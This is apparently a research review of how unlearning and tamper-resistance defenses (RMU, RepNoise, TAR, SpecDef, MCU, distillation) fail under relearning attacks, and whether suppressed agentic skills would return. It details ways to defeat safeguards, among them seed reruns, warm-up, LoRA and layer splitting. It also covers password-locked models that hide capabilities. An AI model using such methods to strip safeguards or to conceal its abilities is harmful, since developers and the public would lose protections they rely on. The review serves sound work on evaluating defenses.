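Hu and colleagues used the lists of names to show how a model can recover a word it is never retrained on. They fine-tuned Llama 2 until it exactly reproduced the lists, which repeated the pair "Anthony Mark". They then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair, and retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". The model began producing "Mark" after "Anthony" again, although "Mark" never appeared in the retraining data. This happened in all 100 test cases when the original lists had seven repetitions of the pair, in 23 with three repetitions, and in none with one.

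Their explanation is that most unlearning losses lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it, but don't break the association between the tokens. When retraining makes "Anthony" likely again, the old association makes "Mark" likely too.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined the activations themselves. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most and ranks them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation across the forget set, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Unlearning mainly moved the activations along the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that movement. Movement along minor directions was much more likely to persist. Their simplified theory gives the share of the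 change that relearning undoes along direction k:

share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one, an attack that has undone 95 percent of the change along the dominant direction has undone only about 3 percent along the minor one. The theory assumes that the model responds linearly to training, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts any particular attack.

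It also suggests why training on such unrelated data can bring the knowledge back. Many kinds of text share the dominant directions, so almost any fine-tuning moves the activations along them. Unlearning that acts mainly on those directions therefore changes the part of the model that ordinary training changes most.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in image classifiers, where it was practical to train a baseline from scratch without the forgotten images. After unlearning, the classifiers got about 50 percent of the forgotten images right. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains none of those images, raised this to nearly 100 percent but left the baseline at 50 percent. This comparison indicates that the knowledge was still present in the unlearned classifiers, but dormant.

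Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties of the weights predict how well an unlearned model resists. One is the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between them. The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the weights on the straight line between the two models:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_original + λ · θ_unlearned, with λ running from 0 to 1

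The two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along this whole line. An unlearned model that is close to the original, with no rise in loss between them, can return to it under almost any training. If the model is further away and the loss rises in between, training has to take another route. Siddiqui and colleagues used this idea to design methods that push the weights further from the original, and reported better resistance to relearning than earlier methods had shown. Their evidence comes from making models forget individual images, which is very different from removing a subject from a language model.

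### Methods built to slow relearning

Xiao and colleagues also proposed a defense, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Before computing the unlearning loss, it subtracts the dominant directions from the activations:

P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, vₖ⟩ vₖ

where h is an activation, the vₖ are the average direction and the strongest principal components, and ⟨h, vₖ⟩ is the length of h along vₖ. The loss then sees only the minor directions, so it puts its pressure where relearning is slow. MCU is an addition to other methods. One of these is RMU, and another is MLP Breaking, which turns the output of the parts of the model thought to store facts away from its original direction. Xiao and colleagues also combined MCU with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), a 2025 method by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang that removes dominant directions from each training update instead of from the loss.

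They tested all of these on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's attack. The table gives percentage accuracy on filtered WMDP questions that the attacker did not train on. The original model scored 64.0 percent on the biology questions and 57.6 percent on the cybersecurity questions.

| Method | Biology before | Biology after | Cybersecurity before | Cybersecurity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
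| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU adds little by itself. The best combination ends close to the 25 percent that guessing would give, with almost no loss of general knowledge. The methods that Deeb and Roger tested held up much worse on knowledge from the model's original training, which is what WMDP measures here. Adding MCU to CIR lowers the score from 29.7 to 26.4 percent, but this difference could be noise, since Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of their own test, which is of similar size, at up to about 5.5 points.

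The attack may also make this defense look stronger than it is. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as holding information specific to individual samples, so MCU may hide each fact in its own way. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss facts hidden this way. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the facts are gone or only hidden.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, insert a projection matrix P = I − QᵀQ after certain layers of the model. The rows of Q are directions associated with the unwanted knowledge, and multiplying an activation by P deletes its component along those directions. If activations had two numbers and Q picked out the first, then (3, 5) and (8, 5) would both become (0, 5), and later layers could not tell them apart.

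Wu and colleagues made Llama 2 7B unlearn one topic from a set of school science questions, how genes lead to traits, and then fine-tuned it on two neighbouring biology topics. After five passes through that data, the model got 38.3 percent of the questions on the unlearned topic right, compared with about 50 percent for models protected by other methods and 35 percent for guessing. A single school topic is a small test, and the method has a weakness if the weights are released. It trains only the projections (Q) and leaves the original weights unchanged, so someone who downloads the model could presumably remove the projections and recover the unlearned knowledge. A developer might prevent this by merging the projections into the neighbouring weights before release.

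Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, applied a similar idea to a model's propensity to write toxic text. They trained a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless continuations by their activations, while training the model to make those activations indistinguishable. They report that this method held up better than competing ones after fine-tuning on ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. The models tested were GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, which are tiny by current standards.

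The scores for MCU, the projection method and the detoxification method all come from their inventors, and it is unclear whether anyone else has attacked these methods. One other team, Xiao and colleagues, has checked CIR by using it as a baseline, but they were also building on it. RMU's inventors had reported encouraging results too, so these scores are better read as upper limits on durability. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed gradient-based unlearning through mid-2026 and found no family of methods that made a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set. They consider any weaker result inadequate for hazardous knowledge.

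### From facts to skills

These explanations require only that the ability is still in the weights and that training can make it accessible again, so they should apply to skills as well as facts. If a developer trained a model as an agent and then suppressed its agentic abilities, a few training examples should bring them back.

Some findings suggest that a skill would return more easily. Hu and colleagues found that recovery was stronger the more often two items had occurred together, and the steps of an agent's work, such as calling a tool and reading its result, constantly occur together. If Yoon and colleagues are right about sentence form, agentic data is also unusually well suited to undoing suppression, because nearly every trajectory has the same layout of instruction, tool call and result. In that case, a trajectory about booking travel could help restore an ability to administer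 servers.

An attacker who wants to train an agent is also better placed than one who wants a hazardous fact. The attacker seeking a fact usually doesn't have it, so a method that hides every fact separately could still protect the ones they lack. But an attacker training an agent can collect examples of the whole skill, so a defense that holds only against training on related material would be little use.

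However, the strongest evidence comes from a test that works only for facts. Deeb and Roger could separate the facts they taught from the facts they tested because each fact was a separate item. They had to filter WMDP partly because some of its questions required a skill, and they say their method can't evaluate the unlearning of an ability such as coding. A model that practises fixing one program gets better at fixing others, whether or not it already had the skill. When fine-tuning restores a suppressed skill, some of the improvement may therefore be new learning, and researchers can only estimate how much by comparing the model with one that was never trained in the skill.

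Multiple-choice scores may also overstate how much a model has relearned. A model can pick the right option with only a partial grasp of the subject, and an agent gets no options to choose from. Hu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU relearned to answer multiple-choice questions but not to complete sentences on the same material. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, the optimised texts that restored much of the test score did not always restore the ability to hold a conversation about the subject. A model that regained 90 percent of its score on a factual test might still fail most fifty-step tasks, at least until further training corrected the remaining errors.

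Material added late in training seems easier to remove, as with the birthdays that stayed forgotten. Developers usually add agentic skills late, so they may be able to remove those skills too. But they could get the same result by releasing the version of the model saved before the agentic training, and anyone with enough trajectories could still teach that version to be an agent.

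## Why did the defenses fail when the attacker's training settings changed?

The RepNoise and TAR papers, unlike the RMU paper, tested their defenses against an attacker who fine-tunes the model, but they tried only a narrow range of attacks. When outside researchers repeated the same attacks or slightly changed the training settings, both defenses often failed. Much of TAR's resistance came from instability that made some training runs break down. The knowledge was still in the model, and any run that didn't break down could recover it.

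### Running the same attack five times

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the defended models that the two teams had published. They mostly used the kinds of fine-tuning that each team had claimed its defense could resist, so a stronger attacker doesn't explain their results.

RepNoise's original tests involved no randomness, because the code always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the code, data, settings and scoring the same but shuffled the examples, running each attack five times with a different random seed to set the order. The original scores fell within the range of the new results. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack.

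They then reran three attacks from the TAR paper on the model with the biology safeguard. The paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP biology score only to about 45 percent. In the new tests, the best of five runs for each attack raised the score from about 25 percent to more than 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score.

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. Suppose an attack works in one run out of five and the runs are independent. The chance that ten runs all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the attacker has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then use a quick test to find which copy of the model has recovered and discard the rest.

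If an attack works 20 percent of the time, a tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, and needs 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work. Five failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 45 percent of the time will still fail five times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

### Small changes that mattered

Each team had written its own training program. When Qi and colleagues used the standard one from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and maintains software for them, attacks on both defenses succeeded more often and more consistently. The model defended with RepNoise then resisted attacks no better than an ordinary Llama 2. The programs differed only in details such as which tokens count toward the loss. A weak attack program makes a defense look strong, and the people who developed the defense have little reason to notice the weakness.

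Qi and colleagues also confirmed that LoRA largely breaks TAR, as its inventors had found. The inventors' headline result hid this by averaging over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one attack on the same data. If the two LoRA attacks restored a model to 60 percent and the other 26 left it at 25 percent, the average would be 27.5 percent, which looks like a success even though an attacker would simply use LoRA.

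Some of TAR's apparent success came from the question format. The first published version of the biology model scored about 25 percent on the standard WMDP format, which presents a bare question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the answer from the written reply. The score rose above 45 percent without any fine-tuning. TAR's inventors had meanwhile found that biology text had contaminated their retain set, and they released a corrected version without this weakness. The attacks described above all targeted the corrected version, although it also gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions.

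Training on harmless data could also undo both defenses. About 100 harmless question-and-answer examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and fine-tuning on TAR's own retain set largely restored the biology score. Like Deeb and Roger, Qi and colleagues take this recovery as a sign that the ability was still in the weights.

### The loss spike

TAR did stop some runs. To find out how, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss during the attacks. It jumped in the first few steps because the gradient, which training uses at each step to update the weights, had become enormous. They suspect that the resulting updates were so large that they damaged the model.

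They therefore started the attack with small steps, which grew over a longer warm-up period and shrank again later. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack recovered most of the biology score every time. This suggests that TAR's resistance depended on the attack's first few steps going wrong.

A model with a single weight w shows how training can fail when a solution is close by. Let the loss be

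loss = ½ · L · w²

so the best value of w is 0. L is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is L · w, and one step at learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηL) · w. If L is 1,000 and η is 0.01, each step multiplies w by −9 and training runs away from the solution. If η is 0.0005, each step halves w. The solution is in the same place in both cases, and the second attacker reaches it by taking smaller steps.

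TAR's objective probably encouraged this kind of obstacle. Its training favored any change to the weights that stopped the simulated attacker, such as making the loss very steep around the released weights. Removing the knowledge would also have worked, but the objective didn't require it.

### A wider search

Qi and colleagues studied two defenses in detail. *TamperBench* covers nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models are versions of Llama 3 with a defense already built in. Two kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its activations while it is running. For each pairing of a model and a kind of tampering, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, about 7,500 trials in all.

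The benchmark scores a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. A trial counts only if the model loses no more than 10 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without that limit, the search could choose models that comply with everything but are useless. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59 to 18 percent.

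With the limit in place, the worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Average scores for the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, so an attacker who searches through settings hardly needs a special method. Smaller searches on two larger models gave similar results. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93.

*TamperBench* also re-implemented seven defenses, including TAR, and applied each to three models. No defense withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four of the seven stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. TAR lowered the average on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

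Some defenses did better against a weakened attacker, who was limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2 percent harmful. After the team tuned the settings of a defense called Booster against this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. A re-implementation of TAR improved from 0.39 to 0.22 on one model. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82.

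The weakened attack resembles fine-tuning by a customer whose data happen to contain a little harmful material. The agentic equivalent would be a company that fine-tunes on customer-service records with a few tool calls in them. A defense might keep that company's model from gradually becoming agentic, but someone who wants an agent would train only on agentic data.

These experiments tested whether models keep refusing, which is a propensity rather than knowledge or skill, so they provide little evidence about methods that keep knowledge out of a model. Qi and colleagues did test knowledge and found the same sensitivity to training settings.

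### Can a developer make training slow enough?

In the one-weight example, a developer who raised the curvature L would force the attacker to take smaller steps and therefore more of them. Domenic Rosati, RepNoise's lead author, later studied the limits of this approach with other researchers. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first repeated the usual relearning attack on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different defenses. The table shows the average number of training steps needed to pass 60 percent on the WMDP biology questions, at three of the five learning rates tested.

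| Defense | Lowest rate | 5 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | not reached (55.8% after 510 steps) | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached (46.8% after 510 steps) | 40 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached (30.7% after 510 steps) | 126 | 66 |

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate could report that TAR resists 510 steps of fine-tuning, yet the same attack succeeds in 66 steps at a higher rate. The defenses do slow the attacker, and at the two higher rates TAR makes the attack take about four to seven times as many steps. But the whole attack still takes fewer than 130 steps, so the delay barely hinders the attacker.

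The theory starts from a standard result about optimization. When the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, the best method that uses only gradients needs about

steps ≈ √(2 · L · d² / ε)

where L is the curvature, d is the distance from the released weights to the solution, and ε is how close to the lowest loss the attacker wants to get. A developer can therefore slow training by increasing d or L. Rosati and colleagues consider d a poor option, because a pretrained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks, and methods designed to push it further away have not worked well. They also rule out trapping the attacker in a bad region of the loss, since such traps are rare, hard to find and possible to escape.

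That leaves curvature, and they built a method called SpecDef to raise it without changing what the model does. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a = 1 and then by b = 1. A developer could change this to a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. The output stays the same, but a small change to b now moves the output a thousand times as far, and with a squared-error loss the curvature along b is a million times higher. SpecDef does this to a few of the model's weight matrices and inserts extra layers to cancel the effect on the output.

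With a large enough multiplier, the defense made ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on the biology material break down at all five learning rates, and it barely changed the model's scores on general tests. Optimization methods designed to cope with curvature also failed to retrain the model.

But Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who knows about the method can undo it. The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the most that the matrix can stretch an input. If M is the largest singular value in a network of n weight matrices, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by splitting each matrix into k matrices, which adds at most (k − 1) · n layers. If M is a million, splitting each matrix into six reduces it to 10. If the developer raises M to a trillion, the attacker has to split each matrix into twelve, which only doubles the size of the attacker's model.

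The test used a small model with 360 million parameters. Against the strongest of three versions of the defense, the attacker needed a model about ten times larger, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This is a real burden, but many attackers could handle it.

A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. Under common assumptions about the data and the network, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while leaving the model's output unchanged. So any defense that does this is open to the same attack. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can prevent accidents and deter attackers with few resources, but can't provide security against capable ones. They call for defenses that don't rely on slowing convergence.

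They also claim that the attack works against any safeguard designed to maximize the time an attacker needs. The proof seems to support a narrower claim, because it concerns obstacles added to a model that otherwise behaves as before. A model that never learned the material is slow to train because d is large, and splitting its layers would not bring it any closer to the solution.

### Would the same failures recur for a skill?

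Shuffling the data, using a standard trainer and adding a warm-up helped the attackers because these changes made training run properly. None of them depends on whether the model is learning biology or how to use a web browser, so they would probably also work against safeguards on agentic training. For example, if a developer blocked agentic training by making the first gradient steps explode, a warm-up should remove that obstacle.

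The attacker may not need to know about the defense. People who train agents already use warm-up, standard software and several attempts, because long training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Many would choose LoRA anyway to save compute.

A developer would also have to confine such an obstacle to agentic data. TAR managed this to some extent for biology, since the defended model could still learn economics. Biology texts have a distinctive vocabulary, but agentic data looks much like ordinary fine-tuning data, so the obstacle would also hinder customers who don't want an agent. SpecDef is an extreme case because it blocks fine-tuning on all data. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions could target particular data, but those versions would still be vulnerable to an attacker who splits the layers.

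The forecast would change if a defense prevented learning in some other way, for instance because the released model lacked something the skill requires. Qi and colleagues found no sign of this in RepNoise or TAR, but their work doesn't show that it is impossible.

### Short test runs and long training

One could object that we can't learn much about agentic training from such short experiments. Qi and colleagues' main attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, and TAR's inventors claimed it could resist attacks of up to 5,000. Someone training an agent may use far more steps, and each training example may record dozens of actions.

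*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured the resistance of eleven models throughout an attack, which is an improvement on testing only at the end. Every 100 steps, it multiplied the model's error rate on the WMDP biology questions by its average score on general tests, and then took the area under that curve. A defense that holds for 400 steps therefore scores higher than one that collapses after 50, even if both have failed by the end. Safety and capability sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack. TAR came last of the eleven because its general capability had collapsed. But the runs stopped at 500 steps and used only 100 questions per test, so they don't show what happens in longer training.

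The objection is serious mainly for defenses that held, because a long run gives training more time to get past an obstacle. It changes little for defenses that failed, since an attacker who recovers an ability in 1,000 steps can stop there or continue. The effect of a delay also depends on whether it is fixed or grows with the length of the run. A defense that adds a fixed 300 steps makes a 10-step attack 31 times as long, but adds only 3 percent to a run of 10,000. A defense that triples the compute needed for each step triples the total for a run of any length. SpecDef also multiplies the attacker's compute, which would hinder long agentic training more than a quick attack on refusals.

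The length of agentic tasks may still help the developer, since a short training run that restores a model's multiple-choice score might not enable it to complete a fifty-step task.

A test of a safeguard against agentic training would therefore need everything Qi and colleagues recommend: several random seeds with the worst result reported, well-tested attack software, a wide search over settings that includes LoRA, and a check on whether training on unrelated data restores the ability. It would also need runs as long as a real agent trainer would use and tasks that take many steps, which makes testing much more expensive than it was for refusals. A search on the scale of *TamperBench* would mean thousands of training runs, each followed by an evaluation on long tasks, while the attacker needs only one run that works. A developer who can't pay for that search could still make a useful claim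 by stating which attacks the safeguard resists and for how long. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating system for burglary-resistant safes, in which one grade certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

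## Do suppressed skills return as easily as suppressed facts?

In small models and on short tasks, suppressed skills return at least as easily as suppressed facts, as long as the attacker has good examples to train on. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments that separated recovering a skill from learning it for the first time. One team hid a skill that they knew the model still had, and another compared the suppressed model with one that had never learned the skill.

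### Skills locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They wanted to know whether developers testing for dangerous abilities can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. Their method also directly tests how easily fine-tuning restores a suppressed skill.

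The training data for the lock pairs each problem x with two kinds of answer:

x → answer from the weak model

password + x + password → answer from the strong model

The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The team included a wrong password in 80 percent of the prompts that called for a weak answer, so that the model would learn to respond only to the right one.

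The password brings out the skill, so the skill must still be in the weights. The score with the password also gives a ceiling for judging an attacker who fine-tunes the model to recover the skill without knowing the password. The main experiments covered four tasks.

| Task | Locked model | Model it imitates without the password | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 |
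| Solving mathematics problems | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 |
| Explaining the fault in a program | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 |

The Pythia models are much less capable than the models that imitate them. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained each Pythia model on the task so that it would make a real, though often poor, attempt at every problem. They used separate problems for the lock, the attack and the final test.

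### One demonstration

On the three tasks that call for long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. For programming and mathematics, the demonstrations came from GPT-4, so they didn't even match the locked model's own way of answering. One program can't teach a model to write programs, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from ability the model already had.

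The multiple-choice exam questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers need fewer because each one carries more information and is harder to memorise. A model can memorise the one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question without using what it knows. A 300-token program gives the training algorithm 300 predictions to correct, and the easiest way to get them right is probably to use the model's existing programming ability.

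The gap between one demonstration and a few hundred therefore reflects the length of the answers more than any difference between skills and facts. Ten examples on neighbouring subjects restored most of the biology that RMU had hidden, so facts don't always need hundreds. Answer length would favour the attacker in agentic training, because a single trajectory can run to thousands of tokens.

Poor demonstrations recovered less of the suppressed skill. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often fell far short of their performance with the password, however many demonstrations were used. On the fault-finding task, even good demonstrations left a large gap. Answers from the strong version of the same model closed it, so the reference explanations were probably hard for the model to imitate.

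Both problems could arise when training an agent, since trajectories from a weak agent might restore only part of the skill, and those from a strong agent with unfamiliar habits might fit the model badly. Neither problem seems likely to stop a determined attacker, who can record several agents and keep only the successful runs. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning often recovers a locked skill when the attacker has no good demonstrations but can check answers.

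Surprisingly, training on a few of the *weak* model's answers also raised the score slightly on two of the four tasks. The team considers this a side effect too small to explain their main results. But it fits the findings on suppressed facts, where even unrelated text could disturb the suppression.

### Unlocking one skill unlocks others

Greenblatt and colleagues then gave the attacker demonstrations from only one part of the locked material. Training on one type or difficulty level of mathematics problem fully restored performance on the others. When they locked both programming and mathematics in a single model and trained it on only one, the other usually came back too. Recovery on the exam questions varied by subject.

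They repeated this with a different password for each domain, which in principle could have led the model to treat the domains separately. Recovery spread about as far as before. However, these locks were of lower quality, since the models did somewhat better without the password and somewhat worse with it than the earlier models. The experiment may therefore overstate how easy well-made separate locks are to defeat. The team's explanation for the spread is that the general difference between good and bad answers stays more prominent for the model than the difference within a particular domain, such as biology.

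If agentic skills behave the same way, a developer can't limit the damage by suppressing web browsing, file handling and programming one at a time, because an attacker who trains the model on trajectories for one may restore all three.

The lock also spread to a category of problems that the team had left out of the locking data. The model performed badly on that category, and unlocking it took about as many demonstrations as usual. This spread would help a developer, who couldn't list every task that an agent might do. But suppressing long tasks could also make the model worse at short tasks that the developer wants to keep for ordinary customers.

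In one variation without a password, the model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. A few correct examples in Spanish restored the skill. A tool-like model made by suppression might behave similarly, writing a good function when a user asks for one but performing badly when the same request arrives inside an agent's loop.

### Copying a model that never learned

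A password lock may make a suppressed skill easier to recover because half of the training data shows the model using that skill. The model therefore keeps practising the skill while learning to hide it. A developer who wanted to suppress agency would leave that half out.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a kind of suppression that involves no password or practice. They trained pairs of small models from scratch. One model in each pair learned a wanted and an unwanted ability, and the other, called the oracle, learned only the wanted one. The oracle is an exact baseline for a model never trained on the unwanted ability, which researchers can rarely get for a large model.

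| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each model | about 100 million parameters | about 300 million parameters |
| Wanted ability | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Unwanted ability | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original training of the full model | 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | 1,000 steps |
| Relearning attack | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |

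They then trained the full model to copy the oracle by minimizing the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities on all the text, including the Korean and the multiplication problems. The divergence fell close to zero, so the copy behaved almost exactly like a model that had never seen the unwanted material. No real unlearning method can aim for a closer match in outputs, because in practice there is no oracle to copy.

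Finally, they fine-tuned the copy and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps and measured progress every five steps. They tried ten learning rates, from one in a million to one in a thousand, and at each point counted the best result any of them had reached. In both experiments, the copy's curve rose far faster than the oracle's, both for these best results and at every individual learning rate.

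Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same oracle. It relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The two copies behaved alike before the attack, so the difference in how fast they relearned must come from what the old weights still held. Training a fresh copy like this is called distillation, and the team later developed it into a defense.

The arithmetic model spent 1,000 steps learning all four operations and then up to 1,000 steps copying a model that could do only two, yet its ability to do the other two could still be recovered. In the language experiment, the attack used about 8 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the Korean text in the full model's original training.

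If a developer trains an agent and then suppresses its agentic skills, behavioral tests provide almost no evidence that the skills are gone. The suppressed model could match the version from before agentic training on every prompt and still be much faster to retrain as an agent.

The arithmetic experiment may not have tested much of a skill. The models multiplied only numbers from 1 to 20, which makes 400 possible problems, so a model could have stored the answers as a table of facts and learned little more than when to look one up. Korean is closer to a real skill, but the language model was hardly fluent even in English. Its loss on English text was 4.9, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.7 percent on the correct next token.

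The same paper tested ordinary unlearning on these abilities. One method trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary whenever it sees the unwanted material. Ten steps of this training cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 percent to about 1 percent, while addition and subtraction fell from 88 to 80 percent. Multiplication and division came back quickly under the relearning attack. RMU did worse on both sets of operations, leaving accuracy at 6.8 percent on the unwanted ones and 62 percent on the wanted ones, which suggests that it's harder to scramble one skill without harming related ones. RepNoise also lost much of its effect on Korean and arithmetic as the attack grew stronger.

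### A wrapper around an intact skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had proposed an explanation for results like these in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They argued that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" that controls when the model uses them. When they fine-tuned such models again on a task that needed the hidden ability, the models soon used it again.

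A simplified model shows why suppression training would leave the skill intact. Suppose the output is g × f(x), where f is the part of the network that multiplies and g is a gate between 0 and 1. Suppression training can reach its target output by moving g to 0. The training error is then zero whatever f computes, so later steps don't change f. An attacker only has to raise g, whereas someone training the oracle has to build f first. If programming and mathematics share a gate, raising it for one raises it for the other, which would account for the way recovery spread between them. Real networks have no single number of this kind, but the argument holds for any loss that depends only on outputs.

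It also suggests that a skill might be harder to recover if the model learned it and learned to hide it at the same time. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on a toy task with 18-million-parameter models. Each problem gave the model four digits and the names of functions to apply in order. For example, one function might turn 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and the next might turn that into 0 0 7 9. The locked models treated 16 of the 32 functions as if they left the digits unchanged.

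Models locked from the beginning of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned the task normally and were locked afterwards. More locking data also made the lock harder to undo. But the attack still worked on all of the models, and even a fourfold increase matters little when the starting point is a handful of demonstrations. The task, a chain of digit functions, is the only one tested that consists entirely of steps that feed into one another. That makes it the closest to agentic work, though it is still far from operating a computer.

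A developer might instead disrupt the model's activations as well as its outputs. Circuit breaking does this, much as RMU does, by training the model so that its internal representations change when it meets unwanted material. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes adding it to a password lock, on the assumption that this makes the skill harder to bring out. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) found some support for that assumption. On a programming task, prompting and direct changes to the activations failed to recover a skill suppressed by circuit breaking, but fine-tuning recovered it. The extra protection therefore did not hold against attackers who can change the weights, the main concern for an open-weight model.

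### Studies that unlearn tool use

Several teams have suppressed abilities that an agent needs, but apparently none has fine-tuned the model afterwards on agentic trajectories to see how fast those abilities return.

Cheng and Amiri come closest to the right target because they try to remove a model's ability to use chosen tools, rather than the influence of individual training examples. They tested how well the models forgot those tools and kept the ability to use others. Even if the forgetting lasted, it would solve only part of the problem, since an attacker can supply a new tool that does the same job.

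Li and colleagues suppressed mathematics and Python programming skills without any training. They noticed that requests for the same skill produce similar activations inside a model's layers. One of their two techniques draws a box around the region where those activations fall, and the model abstains when a request's activations fall inside it. The original weights still hold the whole skill, so someone who has downloaded the model could presumably recover it by deleting the check, without any training.

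*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* gives the most detailed account of training that changes how an agent uses its tools. In the study, a model with 4 billion parameters unlearned facts about famous people and was scored on how much of the correct answers it still reproduced. It scored 44.6 from memory and 68.6 when it could search for the answer. Reinforcement learning then penalized the model for trying to look up the forbidden facts and rewarded it for using tools properly elsewhere. Its score with tools fell to 47.5, and it remained about as good at unrelated tool tasks.

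This shows that training can discourage one use of tools quite selectively, but it changes only the agent's propensity to use them that way. The attacker in the paper chooses the agent's prompts and tools but doesn't retrain the model, so the results don't show whether the change would survive retraining. The researchers also expect some of the effect to fail when an agent is given tools unlike the ones in training.

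The gap extends beyond these papers. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a review of research up to late August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) list the use of a particular tool among the abilities people have tried to remove. They point out that an ability often can't be traced to identifiable training records, so anyone trying to remove it has to define exactly what counts as having it and choose a model to compare against. They conclude that current tests of models aren't enough to establish that a removal survives later updates.

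For agentic training, that comparison model should be easy to find, since developers often save versions of a model during training. A team could take the version saved just before agentic training, train a copy of it into an agent, and then suppress the skills it gained. The team could then count how many trajectories the suppressed model and the earlier version each need to reach the same success rate on long tasks.

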